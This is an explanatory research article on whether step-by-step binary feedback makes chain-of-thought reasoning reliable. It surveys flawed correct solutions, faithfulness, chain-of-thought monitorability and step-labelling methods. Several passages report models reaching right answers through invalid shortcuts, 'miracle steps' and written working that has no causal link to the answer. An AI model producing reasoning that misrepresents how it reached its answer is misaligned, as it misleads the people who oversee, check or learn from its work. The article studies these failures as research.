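# Can Step-by-Step Binary Feedback Make Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Reliable?

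## What does it mean for a chain of thought to be reliable?

A chain of thought is the written working that a language model produces before its final answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They solve more problems in mathematics and logic when they write out intermediate steps first. People can also inspect these steps, and they sometimes find mistakes even when the answer is right. Some researchers have tried to fix this by training models on the steps as well as the answer. For example, *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a yes-or-no verdict on each step. Whether that makes the working reliable depends on how we define "reliable", which isn't obvious.

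Take a problem that asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and suppose a model writes this:

1. The digit 6 appears on the top and on the bottom, so cross it out in both places.
2. That leaves 1 on the top and 4 on the bottom.
3. Final answer: 1/4.

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, here 16, preserves its value. Crossing out a shared digit can change its value, as it does when it turns 26/64, which equals 13/32, into 2/4, or one half.

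A little algebra shows how lucky the model was. Let the top have digits *a* and *b*, and the bottom *b* and *c*. Crossing out *b* preserves the value only if

$$\frac{10a+b}{10b+c}=\frac{a}{c}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 9ac+bc=10ab.$$

The digits 1, 6 and 4 satisfy this condition, since 36 + 24 = 60. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with a two-digit numerator and denominator for which the trick works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The model's working never tests the condition. This is a flawed correct solution, meaning one with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step. Papers also call it a "false positive" or "flawed positive".

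Lin and colleagues use a typical automatic check. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The solution that cancels the sixes scores 1, and so does one that divides by 16. A more sophisticated program of this type would also give them the same score, because it would still use only the final answer, which is the same in both.

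### Steps, labels and feedback

A step is a separately judged piece of a chain of thought, usually a paragraph or a numbered line. Where a step ends is partly convention. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that many methods split the text at sentences or blank lines, so step size varies with the formatting a model learned in training.

Outcome feedback is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Process feedback depends on the quality of the reasoning, judged either step by step or over the whole chain. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on grade-school word problems and measures two error rates separately. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error rate is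 the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one incorrect step. The 16/64 solution counts as an error only in the trace error rate.

Line 1 above is plainly bad, but it is less clear how to label line 2, which correctly reports what remains after the crossing-out and arrives at the right fraction. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it, and holds that after the first such error the correctness of each later step is ill-defined. It therefore labels the whole text up to a given point, so any portion that includes an error counts as erroneous. Uesato and colleagues had similarly asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, and labelled every step from there on "incorrect". Lin and colleagues instead ask for a judgment on each step, so line 2 could count as correct.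 Two datasets with "step labels" can therefore differ on most of the lines after a mistake.

"Binary" means that each item is labelled good or bad on its own, without comparison to any other. A preference pair instead consists of two continuations of the same text, with the better one marked. Dividing by 16 might be preferred to cancelling the sixes, but one hopeless solution might also be preferred to another, so a preference doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), whose *KTO* method Step-KTO extends, point out that binary labels are cheaper and more plentiful than preferences, and that *n* pairs can be split into 2*n* single labels. In principle, splitting a pair of bad solutions this way would label the less bad one "good".

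A binary label also can't record partial correctness. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) grades whole proofs on three levels, with a middle score of 0.5 for sound logic that has minor errors or omitted details. A binary judge would have to mark such proofs either correct or incorrect.

### Valid, complete, and actually used

A reliable chain of thought can mean one in which every step is valid, one complete enough for a reader to check, or one that the model's answer depended on. A chain can have one of these properties without the others.

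The reasoning that cancels the sixes is not valid. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a chain valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A program can check much of this in arithmetic, but a person or a model has to judge validity in ordinary mathematical prose.

Completeness is a separate requirement. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest whole number with exactly six divisors, and a model writes that 12 has the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so the answer is 12. Every statement is true and the answer is right, but the chain never shows that no smaller number qualifies. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey shows why judges may differ on whether the last step is valid. Under one common definition, a step is valid if it can eventually be deduced from the question and the earlier steps,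 even when the text skips the deduction; the survey classifies the skipped deduction under "coherence" instead. By that definition, the conclusion about 12 is valid, as would be almost any true statement in mathematics. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, warn that a model can guess a candidate and check it correctly against the stated conditions without ruling out the alternatives, and that a judge that looks for errors one step at a time can miss the gap.

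Ren and colleagues require more than completeness, and their standard is open to dispute. In one of their examples of "solution hacking", the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. They count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching set must be the right answer. The solution looks valid and complete, though it doesn't use the intended method. It is fair to ask whether a model used the skill an examiner hoped for, but that is a separate question from whether its working is sound.

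Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score completeness in two parts: legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output). A prompted language model grades each from 0 to 4. On hard questions that the models had answered correctly, five reasoning models from 2025 averaged above 95% of the maximum on both scales. These scores are not evidence that the reasoning is valid, and Emmons and colleagues say that confused reasoning can still be legible. The example of the cancelled sixes would probably score well, because the text is clear and anyone who follows it arrives at 1/4.

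The remaining property is whether the model's answer actually depends on the written steps. A model may have seen 16/64 = 1/4 so often in its training data that it would answer 1/4 whatever steps it wrote. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asks whether its own model's written steps are the real ones or "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. If someone edits line 2 to leave 1/5 and the model still answers 1/4, the answer probably did not depend on the written steps.

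A chain can pass this test and still be bad mathematics. If the model really did get 1/4 by crossing out digits, the flawed solution above accurately records a bad method. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that the reverse also happens: a model can print detailed working that an outsider can easily check but that has no causal link to its answer. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can measure this property directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

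This property is usually called faithfulness, but people use the word differently. Lee and Hockenmaier find that most papers use "faithful" for text that is logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence on legibility, but define the term differently and use different measures of faithfulness. Readers therefore need a developer's definitions as well as its numbers to interpret a claim that its chains are legible or faithful.

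### Where the difference matters

A tutoring system needs correct working because that is what it teaches. Uesato and colleagues note that such a system can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but has much more trouble discarding wrong working that leads to a right one. A student who learns to cancel the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, but will then apply the same rule to 26/64 and get 2/4, which is wrong. Students can't be counted on to object, either. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once cancelled the sixes in 16/64 in front of a class of engineering students. Nobody commented for more than a minute and a half.

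Experts who check a model's work need completeness, since they cannot verify a deduction the model leaves out. If the chain is valid and complete, they can conclude that the answer is right, however the model reached it. They can use the chain to predict how the model will handle the next problem only if it also has the third property, that it shows how the model actually works. For software agents, which act on their intermediate conclusions, Nwadike and colleagues add that one incorrect step can do damage downstream even when the final answer is correct.

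Shao and colleagues point out that a reward for correct final answers does not apply to theorem proving, where the derivation is the whole task and there may be no number to compare. For an open problem, nobody has a reference solution. In both cases, the only way to tell whether a proposed proof is correct is to check its steps.

### How training moves a model

The model in training is called the policy. Given a problem *x*, it assigns a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) to every possible solution text *y*, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training changes θ so that good texts become more probable. The reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, is a frozen copy, usually the policy as it stood at the start, against which researchers measure the change. For a single text the measure is the log-ratio:

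$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The log-ratio gets its name because a difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. It is positive if training has made the text more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Suppose the reference model starts simplifying 16/64 either by dividing the top and bottom by 16 or by crossing out the sixes, each with probability 0.5. The trained policy divides with probability 0.9 and crosses out with probability 0.1. The log-ratio is then log(0.9/0.5), about 0.59, for dividing and log(0.1/0.5), about −1.61, for crossing out.

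The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-ratio over the texts that the policy itself writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, so it measures drift. It doesn't show the direction of the drift, so a policy that had moved to crossing out nine times in ten would also score 0.37. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues explain, a model trained only to maximize reward may lose other qualities, such as grammatical text.

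Answer-only reinforcement learning takes its reward from an automatic check of the final answer. Papers often call it RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A well-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning. For each question the policy writes a group of *G* solutions, 16 in this case. Each solution *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and training then compares that reward with those of the rest of the group:

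$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result, *A<sub>i</sub>*, is the group-relative advantage. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, problems differ greatly in difficulty, so a reward that would be excellent on a hard theorem may be poor on easy arithmetic. Comparing solutions to the same problem cancels out that difference.

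If 4 of the 16 solutions in such a group correctly simplify 16/64 to 1/4, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, counting only the reward for the answer and not the equally weighted one that DeepSeek gives for correct formatting. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If one of the four crossed out the sixes, it gets the same 1.73 as the three that divided the numerator and denominator by 16. A solution that reasoned soundly but miscopied its last line gets −0.58, and its valid steps become less probable along with the slip. If all 16 solutions reach 1/4, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero no matter how many solutions crossed out the sixes.

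## How often do correct answers rest on wrong steps?

Answer-only training gives full reward to solutions that reach the correct answer through wrong steps, so it matters how common they are. The best-known count comes from *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024), in which experts looked for the first error in 3,400 solutions, 1,700 of which had a correct final answer. The table gives the share of those 1,700 that had at least one wrong step, which differs greatly between easy and hard problems.

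| Test set | Problems | Flawed correct solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition problems | 94 of 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | 161 of 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level problems | 259 of 500 | 51.8% |

On Omni-MATH, an automatic answer check would have rewarded more flawed solutions than sound ones.

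### How the experts counted

The solutions came from twelve open models from 2024 in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zheng and colleagues had one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, re-divide every solution into steps of similar size. They threw out any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics then read each solution and identified the earliest wrong step, or said there was none. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and any missing condition or justification that the solution's validity depended on. The annotators had the reference solution because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated over some of the Olympiad problems. When the three disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth annotator joined until three verdicts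 matched. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that still had no three matching verdicts after five annotators, about 30% of the total.

The published shares are probably too low, because annotators had more trouble agreeing on solutions with errors, and so those solutions were probably dropped more often. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed immediately on 80.1% of the solutions that were finally labeled error-free, but on only 47.8% of those finally labeled as having an error (a group that includes solutions with wrong answers).

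### Why the share rises with difficulty

Zheng and colleagues found higher error rates on harder problems for all the models. They also left four of the less accurate models out of both Olympiad-level sets, so weaker models do not explain the higher rates there.

Longer solutions explain only a little of the difference between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. Error-free solutions averaged 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH. If each step had carried the same risk of error as on GSM8K, the extra length would have raised the share of correct answers with wrong steps from 3.5% to about 5%, far below the 52% found on Omni-MATH.

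A likelier explanation is that sound solutions become rare faster than lucky ones. Let *s* be the probability that a model solves a problem soundly, and *f* the probability that it reaches the right answer through flawed working. The share of correct answers that are flawed is then

$$\frac{f}{s+f}.$$

Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through wrong steps in 3% of its attempts at any problem. On an easy problem that it solves soundly 90% of the time, about 3% of its correct answers (3/93) rest on wrong steps. On a hard problem that it solves soundly only 3% of the time, half of its correct answers do. The share is higher on the hard problem only because the model produces fewer sound solutions.

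The form of the answer also matters. Many Olympiad problems ask for all the numbers or functions with some property, and a model can give the right one-line answer without correctly writing the page-long proof that nothing else qualifies. Consistent with an effect of answer form, Ren and colleagues' judges detected invalid shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics set, and in 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. PHYBench is among the hardest sets they used, but its answers are symbolic formulas, which may be harder to guess and check than whole numbers. They treat this as only suggestive.

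### Six ways to be right by accident

Zheng and colleagues located errors but did not sort them by type. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how a wrong step can lead to a right answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with answer-only reinforcement learning and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and two American contests, the 2023 AMC and the harder 2024 AIME. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types. Four doctoral students then examined the solutions by hand and could add new types. The final list had six categories.

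| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero; the true solution happens to be *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Sees that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused steps, suddenly writes the correct *x* = 1003 | 21 |
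| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the triangle with the largest area turns out to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The counts add up to 131, though one solution can show several types at once.

These faults are not equally bad. An extra sentence would repair the division by *x* but not the cancelled sixes. In cases of neglected preconditions, unverified assumptions and inductive overgeneralisation, the claim is true in the case at hand but the text fails to establish it. Those three types make up 73 of the 131 labels, so more than half of what Mang and colleagues counted is missing justification, which a lenient marker might accept.

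The coincidences can be hard to spot. In one problem, each round of a procedure reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model mistook each movement for a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because every two rounds return a point to where it was, but the model didn't mention this in its working.

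### Miracle steps

A miracle step is a place where the right result appears without a valid derivation. In one example from Mang and colleagues, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line writes *x* = 73, the correct value.

A longer example concerns an Olympiad problem that asks for every pair of functions *f* and *g* satisfying a certain equation. The model tries two pairs, and both fail. It then tries the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, though nothing in the text leads there. It checks the case *n* = 1, declares success, and gives an invalid proof that no other pair works, confusing applying *f* twice with squaring *n*. Trying out candidates is a normal way to start on such a problem, so a miracle can be hard to tell from a good guess, but the later steps here don't supply the missing proof.

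To see where correct answers come from when the written steps don't produce them, Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could find the answers without any working. They made it output only a final answer and listed its top 64 candidates using beam search, a method that keeps many of the most probable texts. The correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was there for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other types of flaw.

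AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right answer at most 6.4% of the time. The model clearly had some information about the answers before it wrote any steps. The 20-point gap between miracle steps and other flaws is less certain because the hand-labelled sample contains only 21 miracle steps. If the 83% comes from those, the gap amounts to about four problems.

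### Are the answers memorised?

Mang and colleagues suspect that the model saw many of these problems, with their answers, during pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text). When a derivation fails, the model can jump to the answer it remembers. They consider three other explanations and find each insufficient:

- The problems might be easy enough to solve without written steps. But on the competition-level sets the model solves fewer than 20% of problems per attempt even with written steps.
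- The answers might be easy to guess. But OlympiadBench answers include formulas, intervals and functions, and the model found them about as often as AIME's whole numbers.
- The model might use cues in the question to narrow the range. They accept that this happens, since its candidates differ from problem to problem, but doubt that it is the main cause.

The third explanation deserves more credit than they give it. One AIME problem is about the whole numbers up to 2024 and has the answer 809. Its printed candidates include 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. Another problem is about a triangle inscribed in a circle of radius 13 and has the answer 468, and 12 of its 13 printed candidates are multiples of 13. These candidates look more like rough calculations from the numbers in the question than recalled answers.

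A model might also work out the answer internally, without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests this ability in models such as GPT-5.5, using 43 benchmarks with no chain of thought allowed. The higher figure for miracle-step problems doesn't distinguish memory from other explanations. A model can jump to the right result only if it has some access to that result, so guessing, rough calculation and hidden computation would all produce the same gap.

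Other papers offer better, though indirect, evidence of memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a question from a 500-problem sample of MATH, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Mang and colleagues used a newer Qwen model, but *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds signs of the same problem there. It gives Qwen3-4B a contamination score of 45.9% on MATH, compared with about 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model used as the baseline. A model that has memorised a question may well know the answer, but these tests don't show that it used that knowledge in any given solution.

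*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examined chains of thought that never reached a conclusion. On AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, 6.6% of these chains still gave the right answer. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, none did. Memorisation would explain this difference, but so could chance. Only 19 of the 30 new problems produced unfinished chains, and at the old rate, a sample of 19 would contain no correct answers about a quarter of the time.

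*The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that a much stronger model, Anthropic's Sonnet on its low-effort setting, correctly answered two AIME 2025 problems in about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning text. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest. Two problems are too few to generalize from, and the 2026 ones may simply have needed more work.

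Part of the memorisation explanation is that a model could know the answer and still fail to justify it. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models the correct answer in the prompt and scored the models' reasoning. On GSM8K, the quality scores changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so having the answer does not reliably improve the reasoning a model writes.

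Mang and colleagues call the link between miracle steps and memorisation correlational, which seems right. Memorisation probably accounts for some miracle steps on older benchmarks. Finding out how many would require comparing how often they occur on problems published before and after a model's training cutoff.

### Leading models in 2025

Mang and colleagues also tested four of the strongest models of 2025, because a model with 4 billion parameters is small. They assembled 32 questions and had each model solve each one once. Human annotators looked for flaws in the solutions that reached correct answers.

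| Model | Flawed among correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 29.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11 of 26 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48.0% |

These error rates come from questions that Mang and colleagues chose because their small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and every correct answer had rested on flawed reasoning. Such questions are unusually easy to get right for bad reasons. The result shows that strong models also get some of them right through flawed reasoning, but it doesn't show how often they do so on ordinary problems.

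The samples are also small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and from about 30% to 67% for o4-mini. GPT-5 was probably better than o4-mini on these questions, but the order of the models between them is unclear. Mang and colleagues add that o4-mini wrote very terse solutions, which may have inflated its figure because annotators could not always tell whether a skipped step was sound.

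Most of the reported failures are gaps in reasoning. When asked for the last digit of a sum in the 2023rd row of a number triangle, Gemini and Claude computed some early rows, found a repeating pattern and asserted without proof that it continues. In a geometry problem with four points on a line, every model failed to check the different orders in which the points could lie. In another problem, GPT-5 simplified an equation without checking whether a denominator might be zero.

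### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models still reach correct answers through invalid steps. Ren and colleagues audited eleven models' 3,528 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam. A panel of three language models judged whether each solution reached its answer by an invalid shortcut, and no model judged its own work. Among the nine most accurate models, the share of correct answers that the panel judged to rely on shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%. The share was higher for the two least accurate models, at 28.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

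Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The panel found them in 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer model versions generally took fewer shortcuts, but not always. On a shared set of hard problems, the rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

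Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline a problem instead. Under the strictest instruction, the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. So most of the lost correct answers had relied on shortcuts.

They describe their rates as lower bounds because, in a sample of expert-labeled solutions, the panel missed 40 of 103 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. That is reasonable for the sample, where misses outnumber false alarms. It is less safe for a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which takes few shortcuts and writes many clean solutions, so false alarms could outnumber misses.

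A second study from August 2026 found defects in about a third of one model's solutions with correct answers. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 solutions from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026. Of the 1,920 solutions, 1,536 had the right answer, and a jury of other models found at least one real defect in 505 of those. Most of these defects were not severe. Correct solutions averaged 0.99 defects each, of which the jury rated 0.17 as fatal, while wrong solutions averaged 4.86 defects, of which it rated 2.31 as fatal. No human checked these particular verdicts.

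### Why the rates disagree

Published rates range from 3.5% to well over half of correct answers. Differences in problem difficulty explain much of this range, but studies report different rates even on the same problems.

The most extreme case is GSM8K, where *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports that 44% to 63% of three small models' correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, while Zheng and colleagues found 3.5% in ProcessBench. The difference in judging can account for this gap, but the problems and models can't, since both studies used GSM8K and two of Advani's three models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also wrote solutions for ProcessBench. Advani had language models score each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and called a solution flawed if its average fell below 0.8. Under this rule, a two-step solution with one half-marked step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed,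 while a five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages 0.8 and counts as sound. The 44% to 63% range therefore depends on the threshold and the judges as well as on the models being tested.

Results from human judges also differ between studies. To test their automatic judge, Mang and colleagues had people label 859 correct-answer solutions from their answer-trained model and a version trained with rubrics. The annotators found flaws in 44 of 316 solutions on MATH (14%) and 124 of 236 on OlympiadBench (53%). Zheng and colleagues reported 19% and 32% on the same two benchmarks. Some disagreement is expected because the models were different, but neither study's rates were higher on both benchmarks.

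The answer depends largely on what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification if the solution needs it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found 24 flawed solutions among 154 correct answers to hard physics questions, but they do not count a claim as false merely because its proof is missing. A rule like theirs would remove many of the 73 labels for unproved claims in the six-type list. Ren and colleagues instead count shortcuts. When they ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers that their audit had already classified, it flagged 53.0% of the clean ones for local slips and passed 14.7% of the shortcuts.

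Finally, studies differ in whether they judge only the finished solution or everything the model wrote on the way to it. The Nemotron texts averaged about 13,000 tokens, much of it exploratory reasoning in which a model makes mistakes and later corrects them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps in such texts feed into the final answer and found that most of the wrong ones do not. In 40% of these unused cases the model had switched to another strategy, and in a third it had noticed the mistake and corrected it. A judge who counts these errors will report a much higher rate than one who ignores them. Mang and colleagues told their judge to ignore them.

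## Who decides whether a step is correct, and how accurately?

ProcessBench needed at least three experts to read each solution, and training on step-by-step feedback can take hundreds of thousands of labels, so researchers look for cheaper ways to judge steps. They have used paid labellers, sampled continuations of the solution, other language models and proof checkers. Any of these judges can look accurate on average and still miss most solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. Checking only the final answer misses these solutions too.

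### Human labellers

OpenAI's PRM800K, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known collection of human step labels. Paid labellers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for competition problems from the MATH dataset, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. After quality control, about 800,000 labels remained, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

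In PRM800K, a positive step had to be correct, easy to verify and useful. A neutral step was correct and easy to verify but made no progress. Everything else was negative, so a true statement could get a negative label if it was hard to check. Anyone who wants yes-or-no labels has to decide what to do with the neutral steps. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting them as positive.

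The labellers saw the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to tie them to one method. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, so the labels could still contain a fair amount of noise.

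People agree much more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where it is. In a pilot for their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised the second figure to 64%.

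### Why labelling stops at the first error

In the main phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped reading at the first negative step. This saved money and made the comparison with outcome feedback fairer, because step labels then give the same information as outcome feedback, except that they also locate the first mistake in an unsound solution.

Stopping at the first error also avoids the problem of how to label the steps after it. Suppose a model solving 2*x* + 3 = 11 wrongly writes *x* = 5, and then *x* + 1 = 6. The last line follows from the one before it, but it is false because *x* is 4. Whether a step is true and whether it follows from earlier steps usually have the same answer before the first error, but often have different answers after it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) give this ambiguity as their reason for labelling only the first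 error.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that current reasoning models often notice and fix their own mistakes, and that a dataset which stops at the first mistake contains no record of this. Their judge estimates two probabilities for each step *t*. One is the probability α<sub>*t*</sub> that the step breaks a derivation that was valid until then, and the other is the probability β<sub>*t*</sub> that it repairs a broken one. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the derivation is valid after step *t*, then

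$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

Suppose a derivation is certainly valid and the next step breaks it with probability 0.8. Then *p* falls from 1 to 0.2. If the step after that repairs an error with probability 0.9 and can't break anything, *p* rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92.

This is a better description of a long chain of thought, but the repair probabilities are hard to learn. Gan and colleagues take their step labels from PRM800K, which has almost no labels after the first error, so the judge has to learn about repairs mostly from whether the final answer was right. A solution that reached the right answer despite an unrepaired error would then teach the judge that a repair took place. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using answer labels that another model has already filtered.

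PRM800K also has few training examples of solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, because the model had certainly made a mistake in scoring those. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer.

### Labels from sampled continuations

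A cheaper method does without readers. A program cuts the solution off after step *t*, has a model finish it *K* times, and checks how many of the completions reach the reference answer *a*\*. These are Monte Carlo labels, named after the general technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two usual versions, where *a<sub>k</sub>* is the answer that completion *k* reaches and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't:

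$$\text{soft label}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k=a^*],\qquad \text{hard label}=\max_{k}\ \mathbf{1}[a_k=a^*].$$

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that eight completions per step is a common choice, so a ten-step solution needs 80. This takes a lot of computing but no human labour beyond the reference answer.

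A wrong step can get a good label if the model later corrects the mistake. For example, a model has to find the price of 15 tickets at £12 each. It correctly writes that 10 tickets cost £120, but then writes that the other 5 cost £50 instead of £60. In three of eight completions from that step, the model corrects the multiplication and reaches the right answer, £180. The wrong step therefore gets a soft label of 3/8 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a correct step.

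Conversely, a correct step can be labeled incorrect when the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. Suppose a problem asks for the last two digits of 7<sup>2026</sup>, and the model writes that 7<sup>4</sup> = 2401, which ends in 01. This step is correct and useful because it means only the remainder of 2026 after division by 4 matters. That remainder is 2, so the answer is 49. If the model gets the remainder wrong in all eight completions, both labels for its correct step are 0. A model that was better at division would have given the same step a 1.

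In both examples, the label measures the chance that a particular model will reach the answer from this point. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight completions succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>8</sup> if each succeeds with probability *q*. If the model repairs a wrong step 30% of the time, that step will be labeled correct 94% of the time. If the model can finish a hard problem only 5% of the time even from a correct step, that step will be labeled incorrect about 66% of the time.

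In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say that a process reward model (PRM) should judge whether the current step is correct. They call a model that predicts future success a value model. Gadetsky and colleagues note that papers use "PRM" for both kinds of model.

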